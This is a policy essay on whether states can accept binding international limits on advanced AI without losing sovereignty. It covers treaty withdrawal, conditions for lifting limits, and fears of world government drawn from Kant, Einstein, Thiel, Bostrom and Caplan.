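Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Kerry (2026) warned in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* that American exporters already faced other countries' growing ambitions for AI sovereignty and growing frustration with the United States. According to CEPA's *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor*, Lutnick had proposed at the June G7 summit that "trusted partners" get privileged access to the most advanced models. Partners would get better technology, but Washington would decide who counted as trusted.

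The episode does not refute everything Kratsios said. His offer included open models, which a country can download and run on its own machines, and nobody in Washington could have switched those off. But for eighteen days foreign governments and companies had no right to use the strongest American models, and no treaty or global regulator was involved.

### How other governments use the word

Chinese officials invoke sovereignty as often as American ones do, but in support of global governance. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in 2023, calls on suppliers of AI to respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they supply. In September 2025 a deputy foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, listed five principles for governing AI and put sovereign equality first. He argued that every country has a right to develop AI, whatever its size or wealth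 (Ma, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). In August 2026 the ministry's coordinator for AI, Sun Xiaobo, called for "universally accepted international rules" with the UN as the main channel (Sun, *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*).

Global rules are easy to reconcile with sovereignty if each rule needs every state's consent. Verified limits on AI would be a harder test of the Chinese position. A government that believes in an equal right to develop AI could accept a cap that applied to everyone, but would have grounds to reject one that froze an American lead. Neither official said whether sovereign equality is compatible with foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres.

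India's government uses "sovereignty" mainly to mean domestic capability. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the American think tank IAPS, contrasts this with France's emphasis on independence from concentrated technological power. Prime Minister Narendra Modi's version includes the principle that "Data belongs to those who generate it", and his government used the summit to present Indian-built models and more than $250 billion in investment pledges. None of this rules out a treaty, but India has long guarded its legal sovereignty when it thinks a treaty is unfair. It never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else.

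The members of the European Union have gone furthest in sharing sovereignty. They have a common AI law, and a member that is outvoted on most European legislation must still obey it. In its statement to the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July, the European Union (*Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026) announced plans for a "sovereign AI ecosystem" built on publicly funded supercomputers. Its members have each given up some freedom to legislate, partly in the hope that together they will depend less on others. This is the best evidence that binding rules can increase autonomy. But the arrangement took decades to build and required a common court and an elected parliament, and the United Kingdom still left.

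Smaller states often seem more worried about exclusion than about rules. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group in the consultations before Geneva to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. In *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for multilateral commitments backed by money. A country with no advanced AI laboratory gives up little by accepting limits on them, so it can reasonably ask for something in return.

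Ten days after the Geneva meeting opened, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) counts 37 members, most of them in Asia, Africa and Latin America. The founding agreement promises respect for national sovereignty, but SESEC considers it an open question whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards in practice. If they did, they would keep their legal sovereignty but lose some autonomy. Kazakhstan, a founding member, guarded against this risk by joining Pax Silica, an American-led group that secures supplies of chips and minerals, three weeks before the Shanghai signing.

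### The argument for refusing a treaty

The fear of losing legal sovereignty can be set out as an argument:

1. An effective agreement must bind a state even when the state would rather be free of it.
2. A state that accepts such an agreement hands final authority to others.
3. Authority is hard to recover once a state has handed it over.
4. A state should therefore refuse.

An agreement does not always need to force states to comply. In a stag hunt, a state that trusts its rival to hold back will want to hold back too. But governments change their minds, and Lennart Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects them to revise their views of AI's risks and benefits faster than their views on most other subjects. If a limit lapsed whenever a signatory changed its mind, that signatory's rival would have little reason to hold back, so the first premise holds for any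 limit meant to last.

Agreements also differ in how tightly they bind governments. A government that violates an ordinary treaty may face sanctions or a complaint to the UN Security Council, and it loses some of its reputation, but it can still decide that the violation is worth the consequences. Finke also describes proposals in which the signatories hold digital keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that one of them could halt development by withholding its key. A government that changed its mind about the agreement could then find that it no longer controlled its own computers. This scheme would deter cheating far better than a threat to a government's reputation, but it also gives governments the most reason to fear losing sovereignty.

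### Whether a treaty gives authority away

International lawyers have a standard answer to the claim that a state gives up its sovereignty by signing a treaty, and it comes from a dispute over the British steamship *Wimbledon*. In March 1921 the ship, chartered by a French company, arrived at Germany's Kiel Canal with 4,200 tons of munitions for Poland, which had been at war with Soviet Russia. German officials refused to let it through because Germany was neutral, but the Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the canal open to the ships of all nations with which it was at peace.

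In the *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923), the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state does not abandon its sovereignty by making a treaty, although the treaty restricts how it may use its sovereign rights. Germany had argued that the right to remain neutral was an essential part of its sovereignty, and that it could not have renounced that right in advance. The judges wrote, "The right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty". A state that could not make binding promises would have less power than one that could, much as an adult legally barred from signing contracts is less free than other adults.

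This settles the legal question better than the political one. Germany had to let the munitions pass whatever its government thought, and calling the obligation an exercise of sovereignty did not make it less restrictive. *Clinching the Concept of Sovereignty*, a later study of the case, describes the Court as circumventing the tension between treaties and sovereignty. Walther Schücking (1923), a dissenting judge, invoked the doctrine that such a right over a foreign state's territory should limit that state's sovereignty as little as possible.

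Germany's consent was also questionable, because its government had signed the Treaty of Versailles under threat of invasion. An AI agreement could cause a milder version of this problem. Finke expects the first signatories to press other states to join, since the dangers would affect everyone. A small country that signed because it needed to keep its access to chips would have legally consented, but it might not feel that it had consented freely.

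The *Wimbledon* ruling is most persuasive about fixed obligations. Germany knew what it had promised about the canal, and a government that agrees never to train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations also knows what it has promised. It knows much less about what it will have to do if it agrees to obey whatever limits an agency sets in future, or any pause that the institutes in the conditional AI safety treaty might order.

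Negotiators can make a treaty amendable without giving anyone the power to bind a state without its consent. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lets a majority of the parties approve an amendment, but the amendment binds only the states that ratify it. This process is slow. Better training methods would soon make a fixed AI limit too loose, and a single large state could hold up every reduction. An agency could adjust the limit within weeks, so faster change in AI strengthens the case for states to give up the kind of authority they most want to keep.

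### Whether a state can leave

Most arms control treaties allow countries to withdraw. Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, lets a country leave "in exercising its national sovereignty" if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The country must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and explain what the events were, but it does not need their permission, and no court has to agree that the events were extraordinary.

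States do use withdrawal clauses. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 so that it could build missile defences, and it has twice given notice that it would leave the Paris climate agreement. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would end the Washington Naval Treaty, which expired two years later. The third premise is therefore mostly false as a claim about law.

A state can sometimes leave a treaty even if it has no exit clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party may leave if all the others consent, or if the parties meant to allow withdrawal. In rare cases, it may also leave because of a fundamental change in circumstances that nobody foresaw. Finke thinks this could apply if a state outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

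A country that withdrew from a treaty would regain its legal right to develop advanced AI, but regaining lost capability would be harder. If it had dismantled its largest data centres, or lost its researchers to other work, withdrawal would not restore them. The leading country has the most to fear from this. American models have been about seven months ahead of Chinese ones on average, according to the estimate that Finke uses. If China caught up during a treaty, the United States could withdraw and resume racing, but it would have lost that lead.

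An easy exit also creates risks for everyone else. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Many governments still do not accept that the withdrawal was valid, but their objections did not stop the test. A party to an AI treaty could likewise prepare while still a member and leave when it was ready.

A state that planned to leave a treaty might not have to prepare much. At 40% of capacity, the chips that Chinese companies held at the end of 2025 could perform about 4 × 10²⁵ operations in a day, forty times the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft. A state that kept that many chips under a treaty could therefore exceed the limit within an hour of leaving, and a state that expects its rival to do this has less reason to sign. A long notice period gives the remaining states time to respond, but a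 state that wants to leave because of an emergency will not want to wait.

### How limits could end, and who would decide

Governments could withdraw in an emergency, but they would also want to know when the limits will end if everything goes well. Finke presented a paper on this question at a workshop in Seoul in July 2026. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have agreed to cap the compute used in training, that other states with weaker AI industries have not joined, and that nobody can switch off a violator's chips. The cap rises when the signatories meet a "relaxation condition", and a high enough cap effectively ends the agreement.

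Such conditions preserve sovereignty because a government knows from the start that it is accepting a restriction with a way out. Finke rates seven possibilities, including having no condition at all, and these are some of the ratings:

| Condition for raising the limit | Preserves sovereignty | Reflects the real danger | Easy to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Low | Medium | High |
| A fixed date | Medium | Low | High |
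| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | High | Low | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High |
| A joint global AI project exists | Low | Medium | High |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | Medium | High | Medium |
| Conditions that signatories specify later | High | Not rated | Not rated |

The ratings are one researcher's judgement, made for the following reasons. A fixed date is easy to check and has many precedents. But it passes whether or not anyone has learned to control AI, and companies that expect the limit to lapse can spend the last months getting ready. If lifting the limits depends on an absence of incidents, someone who wants to keep them could be tempted to cause one. A joint global project might become more powerful than any single member. If the agreement required a particular state to join the project, that state could keep everyone else under the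 limits by staying out.

Finke rates only one condition, progress in safety, as a good guide to the danger, and it is hard to define without giving experts authority over governments. A council of scientists could estimate the probability of catastrophe and lift the limits once that probability was low enough. But governments might weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the council, or be more willing to take risks, and would then see its decision as an intrusion. The council could instead answer only narrower questions, such as whether researchers can prove that a system meets certain safety requirements. That would leave governments more discretion, but a system could meet every requirement and still be dangerous in a way nobody had thought to test.

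Finke's own recommendation would postpone the decision. The limits would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them. The signatories would have to agree to those conditions, or else extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any signatory could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built an advanced data centre. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no state outside the agreement could build advanced AI.

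Finke models this proposal on the ozone regime. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments agreed to study the damage to the ozone layer, and two years later they set binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI moves faster than ozone depletion, Finke proposes setting the limits first and then researching when to lift them.

No government would have to accept a condition it disliked, but this is also the plan's weakness, because a state that wanted to race again could reject every proposal for five years and then refuse an extension. By then, even at the slowest rate of improvement Barnett cites, threefold a year, one operation on the same chips would achieve as much as 243 do at the start. The end of the agreement could then allow a larger jump in AI capabilities in a few months than the race that the agreement had interrupted.

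Finke argues that governments would care less about preserving sovereignty if they were more afraid of AI. In the 1960s, many governments feared nuclear war enough to accept inspections by an international agency on a scale nobody had accepted before. Finke assumes that the signatories would fear AI about as much. Few governments show that level of fear today, and the rest will probably demand easier exits than the paper recommends.

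### What a state keeps by refusing

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if refusing left a state with more control over its future than signing. Many states have little control to protect. The UN's scientific panel on AI, whose report Tanner and colleagues summarise, estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries. Any of those countries can refuse a treaty and still have no say in what the leading laboratories build.

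Uncontrolled AI would leave such countries with even less control over their own affairs. If a laboratory abroad lost control of a superintelligence, every government would still have the legal right to make its own decisions, but it might be that none could carry them out. A state that agreed to limits would give up the right to build something it probably could not build anyway, and would gain some protection from what others might build.

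The reply is strong for most governments but weaker for the United States and China, the two that matter most. The United States can already decide what its own laboratories do, and China has a large AI industry, so both would give up real choices. For them, the strength of the reply depends on how likely they think AI is to escape control, which is the original disagreement. Smaller states might also answer that an agreement written by the United States and China would replace one kind of dependence with another.

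### Frazier's case against strong AI sovereignty

Some governments hope to escape this choice by building their own AI. Frazier uses "strong AI sovereignty" to mean complete domestic control of the AI stack, and "weak AI sovereignty" to mean relying on trusted allies for some of it. Most countries have settled for the weak kind, using American chips or openly available Chinese models. In April 2025, Frazier expected more of them to seek the strong kind and thought this would be bad for nearly everyone.

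His main argument is that states which treat AI as a matter of national security will build it for national security. Only large companies and state-backed projects can afford the chips and power stations, and governments will direct the money towards weapons and intelligence at the expense of medicine or education. Research that used to be shared across borders will move into secure laboratories. Each country's precautions, including its data centres, will then look threatening to the others, as warships do in Jervis's spiral model, and the pursuit of sovereignty will create the hostility it was meant to guard against.

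Strong AI sovereignty could also make a treaty harder to reach. Two countries have nine tenths of the largest AI computers, so an agreement between them would cover most of the problem. If ten countries had advanced AI industries, ten governments would have to sign, and in the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, teams take more risks as their number grows. But most national projects are far too small to matter to a limit on the largest training runs, so only the few countries rich enough to build advanced AI industries could make a treaty harder to reach.

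Frazier suggests two alternatives. Governments could each put a fixed share of their military AI budgets, such as 5%, into independent national endowments that develop AI for public purposes. This would require no treaty or loss of sovereignty, but it would not slow the race. More ambitiously, countries could join tiered agreements under which governments share technology by default and must justify withholding it. Members that accepted more inspection would get more advanced technology. Frazier admits they would have to give up some domestic control.

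The events of June 2026 make the second proposal both more attractive and less believable. It is more attractive because Washington's partners had no rule obliging it to justify a cut-off. But they also saw that a supplier under pressure may act first and explain later, so a cautious government could conclude that it can rely only on its own models. Frazier anticipated this problem, since he expected dependence on others to become politically untenable as AI grew more important.

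### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

If a treaty limits sovereignty only slightly, its drafters can try to calm people's fears by saying so in the text. The World Health Organization's member states did this in the Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted in May 2025 to improve cooperation on surveillance, vaccines and treatments. Article 22 denies the WHO's secretariat "any authority to direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" national laws or policies, and it specifically mentions lockdowns and vaccine mandates. The agreement binds only countries that ratify it.

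From 2023, a conspiracy theory nevertheless spread that the agreement would let the WHO take over national health policy. In some versions, the WHO would impose lockdowns, censor speech, introduce digital identity documents or send troops to vaccinate people by force. These claims kept circulating even though fact-checkers repeatedly debunked them and the WHO and several governments contradicted them.

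Clear drafting failed to stop the rumours for several reasons. The rumours began two years before the final text, while governments were still negotiating, and drew on misreadings of early drafts and of a separate set of health rules. Few people read treaties, and a disclaimer reassures only readers who trust the institution to respect it. It will not persuade someone who believes that the WHO's officials lie.

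The drafting worked better with governments, which adopted the agreement with no votes against and eleven abstentions. The United States had already abandoned the negotiations in January 2025, when it began to leave the WHO. Its stated reasons also included the WHO's handling of COVID-19 and the size of American contributions, so the rumours alone do not explain the most important absence. Precise wording seems to help officials who have to decide what they are signing much more than it helps a public that distrusts the people who wrote it.

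An AI treaty would be harder to defend in this way because its drafters could not honestly copy Article 22. That article denies any power over national policy, which is accurate because the WHO agreement grants none. A verified limit on training runs would be meant to change national policy, since each government would have to forbid some of its own companies' projects and allow some outside checking. A clause denying this would either be false or leave the limit without force.

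Drafters could still make narrower promises that were true. They could confine the limits to the few organisations able to train the largest models, bar inspectors from examining what ordinary people do with AI, give the agreement an end date and require each country's legislature to approve any extension. Officials could point to these provisions when opponents exaggerated. They would have to publish the provisions before rumours about the drafts took hold, although diplomats usually prefer to negotiate in private.

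## Fear of a global dictatorship

Some opponents of a global AI agency fear that an authority strong enough to stop dangerous AI everywhere would end up ruling everyone, with nobody left who could remove it. Its drafters can promise that it will inspect only the largest data centres, but these opponents will doubt that the promise could hold. People who care little about national sovereignty can share the fear, because such a ruler would oppress the citizens of every country.

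### International rules, world government and singletons

Most proposals to limit AI call for international governance. States agree on rules and may give an agency a few tasks, but they keep their own armies and courts and can usually leave. A world government would be a single authority above states that could make law and enforce it on them. Voters might be able to elect and replace it. A global dictatorship would be a world authority that nobody could hold to account or remove.

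The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a broader term, "singleton", as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major matters such as taxation and territory. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. A singleton could solve problems that rival states fail to solve, including arms races, but if it turned bad, no other power could limit the damage.

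A treaty between the United States and China would not by itself create a singleton or a world government. Both countries would keep their nuclear weapons, so neither could rule the other by force, and their inspectors could not rule anyone. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* also treats world government and strong coordination between states as separate ways to stop competition from producing a future that almost nobody would choose. A joint monopoly on AI development would come closer to world government, because one body would hold the most powerful technology.

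### Kant's despotism and Einstein's critics

Immanuel Kant wanted to end war, but he opposed merging all states into one and instead recommended a league of free states with no power to coerce its members. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he argued that laws lose force as a government's territory grows. He concluded that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism", which would stifle people's capacity for good and then collapse into anarchy. Modern fears are darker because technology might let such a despotism last.

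In October 1947, Albert Einstein published an open letter urging the UN General Assembly to turn the United Nations into a world government. He wrote that if the Soviet Union refused to join, other countries should form a partial world government and let it join later. Four leading Soviet scientists replied the next month in the magazine *New Times*. They argued that "world government" was a cover for the supremacy of capitalist monopolies, and that the Soviet people had not fought off foreign armies only to surrender their independence.

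Einstein answered in February 1948 that he understood why a country that had suffered so much from invasion would be defensive. But he found it odd that opponents of economic anarchy should defend anarchy between states. He argued that avoiding total destruction had to come before every other aim. In a 1945 article in *The Atlantic*, he had written that he feared the tyranny of a world government, but feared another war more.

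The Soviet scientists feared rule by the United States more than dictatorship in general, and the two fears call for different safeguards. A constitution with elections and courts might reassure someone who, like Kant, worries that a world government would become despotic, but it would do little to reassure a government that expects its rivals to outvote it.

Einstein's own plan also shows how a limited authority can grow. In the 1945 article, he proposed that a world government control all military matters and have one other power, to intervene in countries where a minority oppressed the majority. That power could have justified intervention in much of the world, including the Soviet Union.

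### Thiel's argument without the theology

Peter Thiel, the billionaire who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, is the best-known person to express this fear about AI. He has done so in an interview recorded for the Hoover Institution in October 2024, in private lectures in San Francisco and Rome, and in two essays written with Sam Wolfe for the religious magazine First Things. Thiel talks about the Antichrist, by which he means, among other things, the final dictator of a one-world state. The political argument doesn't depend on the Bible:

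1. Fear of catastrophe creates demand for a global authority.
2. To stop dangerous AI, that authority would need worldwide surveillance and force.
3. Its power would not stay confined to AI.
4. With no rival outside it, nobody could remove it.
5. The cure may therefore be worse than the disease.

Thiel arrived at the first step through two novels from the early 1900s in which a charismatic figure takes over the world with hypnotic speeches. He considers this a plot hole and thinks nuclear weapons now provide the missing explanation, because people who are frightened enough will accept a surveillance state they would otherwise reject. First Things' *Voyages to the End of the World* illustrates this with the comic *Watchmen*, in which a billionaire stages an alien attack on New York that kills millions, and the frightened superpowers form a world government.

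For the second step, Thiel told the Hoover Institution that stopping anyone from programming a dangerous AI would require the authorities to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". He compared the resulting state to East Germany with no possibility of escape. For the third, according to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), he treats existing tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions as parts of an emerging system of world control. He also described Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who want world government to stop science.

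Thiel objects to the slogan "one world or none", from a 1946 film about the atomic bomb, because it makes world government look like the only alternative to destruction. He does not say that catastrophe is unlikely. "Antichrist or Armageddon" presents both world government and destruction as evils and encourages people to look for a third way. But Reason notes that he refuses to offer a "systematic formula" for finding one. He therefore gives a reason to fear a global authority without explaining how else to stop a dangerous AI project.

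His two other arguments are weaker. He first argues that people should worry more about a world state than about catastrophe because nobody else is worried about a world state. Neglect is a reason to study a danger, but it doesn't make the danger likely, and the rumours about the World Health Organization's pandemic agreement suggest that many people already fear world government. He also argues that halting technology is dangerous because a society without growth becomes nastier and more autocratic. *EA as Antichrist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, links this argument to AI by describing AI as apparently the only source of technological growth in the near future. But a limit on the largest training runs need not end growth, because people could still use existing AI.

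### Thiel's investments

Critics say these views suit Thiel's business. In *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, Lichtenberg (2026) observes that Thiel's Antichrist resembles the people who want to regulate his companies. Thiel was an early backer of dozens of AI firms, and Palantir benefits from light regulation of surveillance. Fortune (2026) reports a critic's charge that Thiel's own vision would replace democracy with an elite "superplutocracy" that watched over humanity.

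Thiel's conflict of interest is a good reason not to rely on his judgement alone about how likely a world dictatorship is, but it does not make any of the five steps false. Einstein had the same fear without any financial interest in AI, and the economist Bryan Caplan published a fuller version of the last two steps in 2008. Lichtenberg allows that Thiel may be sincere, but overstates how directly the second essay attacks regulators. That essay, First Things' *The Pope and the Antichrist*, is mostly about Pope Benedict XVI and mentions AI only once, as a danger that young people fear.

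Palantir's business bears more on the second step. According to PBS's *Peter Thiel brings his lectures on the Antichrist to the Vatican's doorstep*, the company has been assisting the Trump administration's campaign to deport migrants. National governments are already building powerful surveillance systems without any AI treaty, so rejecting a treaty would not prevent them from doing so.

### Whether fear produces a global authority

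History only partly supports the first step. Fear has created demand for a world authority several times, but each time governments have refused to give it the power to rule them. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations, the two most ambitious attempts at limited world government, both grew out of world wars. Neither became a real government. Two superpowers then lived under the threat of nuclear war for decades, and they responded with treaties but kept thousands of warheads.

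Michael Kratsios of the White House has also warned that global governance of AI could lead to tyrannical control. Because he is a senior official of the leading AI power, his view is some evidence that fear of world government can reduce demand for it. AI might still frighten governments more than nuclear weapons did, or help one government impose an authority on the others.

### Bostrom's case for stronger control

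Bostrom makes the best-known case on the other side in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning they brought both benefit and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck. Atomic bombs, for example, need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If anyone could have made a bomb from glass, metal and a battery, a treaty on uranium would not have saved the world's cities.

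Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless humanity leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake, and people have widely differing motives. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall in world output of more than 50% lasting over a decade.

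Bostrom concludes that general protection would require extremely effective policing and strong global governance. But he leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and whether these measures would be desirable overall. Thiel's description of him as an advocate of world government is therefore too simple. Bostrom also warns against "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that well-meaning people could build and a later ruler could switch on.

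In Bostrom's analysis, a global authority would need to watch everyone if any small group could cause a catastrophe, because the police would have to be able to stop individuals before they acted. He doubts that surveillance of citizens would help much if the danger came instead from a few powerful states that each gain by acting first. Those states would need a way to restrain each other. Today's AI race is closer to the second case, because the largest training runs need tens of thousands of specialised chips.

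### What the nuclear and chemical inspectors became

Two agencies already inspect dangerous technologies around the world. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, monitors more than a thousand nuclear sites and other locations. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, founded in 1997, has about 500 staff and verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons. Neither has an army or can arrest anyone. An agency that inspected only large groups of chips could work in much the same way, and its inspectors would have no reason to read private messages or enter homes.

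The agencies' powers have grown, as Thiel's third step would predict. Nuclear inspectors failed to find Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991, and their agency later drew up a protocol that gave them wider access, though only in states that accept it. The chemical weapons agency used to report only whether an attack had taken place, but in 2018 its members voted to let it also name those responsible for attacks in Syria. Russia opposed the change and lost, so an agency can gain powers against the wishes of a major state.

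Even so, neither agency has come close to governing its members. In 2002 the members of the chemical weapons agency dismissed its director, José Bustani, after the United States campaigned for his removal, and an international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. The case suggests that an inspectorate is more likely to fall under a powerful state's control than to gain control over states.

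Thiel has a better example in SWIFT, the messaging network that banks created for international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials began secretly searching its records for terrorist financing, and newspapers revealed the programme in 2006. European governments later made the network disconnect Iranian and Russian banks. Governments found these other uses for SWIFT once most of the world's banks depended on it.

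Because so many people will depend on AI, controlling it would be more like controlling payments than nerve gas. A chemical weapons inspector who exceeds her powers can learn secrets about chemicals, but an agency that licensed all advanced AI could influence medicine, industry, research and war, and governments would compete to control it. The agency's power would be least likely to spread beyond its original purpose if it could only check a fixed limit. The risk would be greatest if it ran a joint monopoly, because it would then own the strongest AI in the world, whereas nuclear inspectors have never had nuclear weapons.

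### If ordinary hardware is enough

Inspectors can concentrate on data centres only while dangerous AI needs large numbers of specialised chips. Better training methods could remove that need. In the earlier example, a dangerous model needs 10²⁶ training operations today, and on Barnett's figures that number falls 3-fold to 60-fold each year. A powerful gaming computer capable of 10¹⁴ operations a second, running at 40% of capacity, completes about 10²¹ in a year. It could train the model in a year after about ten years of progress at the slower rate, or less than three at the faster rate.

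These are rough figures, and a single gaming computer has too little memory to train a large model efficiently. But they show how the people under surveillance would change:

| Hardware needed to train dangerous AI | Whom the authorities would have to watch | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of specialised chips | Owners of large data centres | Nuclear inspections |
| A few dozen specialised chips | Many companies, universities and laboratories | Chemical weapons inspections |
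| A gaming computer | Anyone with a powerful computer at home | Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" |

In the Panopticon that Bostrom imagines, everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, or one for every 180 citizens. At that ratio, a world authority would need about 45 million staff, but AI could replace most of them. Bostrom calculates that if the system cost $140 per person a year, covering everyone would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output.

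Thiel's second step would then be much closer to the truth. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises two objections to Bostrom's reasoning. The first is that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. Bostrom answers that even one person in a million, or about 8,200 people today, could be too many. For AI the objection is weaker still, because someone could lose control of a superintelligence without wishing anyone harm.

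The post's other objection, that technological development need not continue, is more useful to advocates of an agreement. They could try to slow research on training methods so that dangerous AI never becomes easy to build, or, as in Plan A, use a limited period of restraint to learn how to control it. If that period ended without a solution, governments would have to either let the limits lapse or monitor ever smaller computers. Thiel's warning applies most strongly to such monitoring.

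Waiting is also dangerous. Bostrom notes that a surveillance system on this scale would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning. He suggests that a system designed carefully and built in calm conditions could even reduce the risk of totalitarianism if it kept governments from building a worse one in a panic. But people would live with the careful system's risks from the day it was ready, even if no such discovery ever came.

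### Caplan on why tyrannies end

Caplan's chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), gives the most detailed argument for the fourth step. It attributes the end of the twentieth century's totalitarian regimes to changes in leadership. Stalin and Mao faced no serious internal threat and ruled until they died, even while millions of their subjects starved. Their systems changed under later leaders who were no longer willing to accept such losses. Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping freed much of China's economy, and Gorbachev's reforms ended in the collapse of the Soviet state.

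Caplan thinks the new leaders changed course largely because freer countries existed. Senior officials travelled, saw that people abroad were richer and happier, and lost faith in their own system. A regime could shut out the world, as North Korea has done, but it would then fall behind and might become easy to conquer. But if a world government turned totalitarian, its officials would have no better society to compare with their own, and it could stagnate for centuries without a rival overtaking it.

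The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people under a world government could not "vote with their feet" by moving to a better-governed country, and that voters would probably know even less about it than about their national government.

Unlike Thiel, Caplan does not think surveillance would do much to make tyranny last. Totalitarian states kept the public under control without advanced technology, and the real threat to them came from officials who privately doubted the system. He worries more about brain scans that could detect such officials, and about medicine that could keep a dictator alive indefinitely. AI could have a similar effect, because a ruler who replaced officials with obedient software would have fewer doubters to fear, although someone would still have to inherit control of it.

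There is also good reason to doubt that such a regime could get started. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* points out that the regime would first have to dominate much of the world, and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change. The fourth step is convincing for a world with only one government, but it does not apply to an agreement between rival states that keep their own armed forces, because each remains an outside power that could resist the agency or leave.

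### Whether the cure is worse

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand, though he admitted that his figures involved guesswork. His estimate dropped to 0.1% if the number of countries did not fall in that time, and rose to 25% if it fell to one.

Suppose an AI treaty raised the chance of a single world government by 10 percentage points. By Caplan's estimates, this would add about 2.5 points to the risk of lasting totalitarianism. If totalitarianism on that scale were as bad as extinction, the treaty would need to cut extinction risk by more than 2.5 points to be worthwhile on these grounds alone. If the treaty raised the chance of world government by only 1 point, it would need to cut extinction risk by more than a quarter of a point.

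Many advocates think the danger from AI is far greater than that, but a sceptic could reject either number. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, in which case the danger from AI would have to be greater still to justify risking it. He also warns that remedies have often turned out to be worse than the supposedly intolerable problems they were meant to solve. But he grants that if humanity were doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil. His own fear was moderate, since he wrote on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost sleep over the subject.

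The comparison depends above all on how likely a treaty is to turn into a world government. Caplan describes one path, in which a global environmental agency gradually takes over its members' domestic policies, much as Europe's economic community became a political union. But the European example also counts against him, because the union gained a great deal of power while its members stayed democratic enough for one of them to hold a referendum and leave.

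The Machine Intelligence Research Institute accepts that the controls it wants carry some risk of authoritarian rule, but argues that the present course is more dangerous. Its reasoning resembles Einstein's. It believes that anyone who builds superintelligence with current methods will very probably cause human extinction, so even a considerable risk of tyranny would be preferable. A reader who put the risk of extinction at 1% could accept the rest of the argument and reach the opposite conclusion.

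### Guerreschi's safeguards

Rufo Guerreschi, who leads the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, also grants that a global authority over AI could become a dictatorship. He wants its founders to guard against this with a federal, democratic constitution and to require warrants for intrusive searches.

In a federal system, the global authority would deal only with dangers that countries could not handle alone, and national governments would keep their other powers. Thiel rejected a similar idea in his interview for the Hoover Institution. He argued that if the danger is absolute, too much of the power has to be held at the top, since nobody would leave nuclear weapons to the city of Palo Alto. A federation could partly answer this objection by letting its members keep their armed forces. Some of them could then resist the authority if it exceeded its powers, but they could also resist its legitimate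 decisions.

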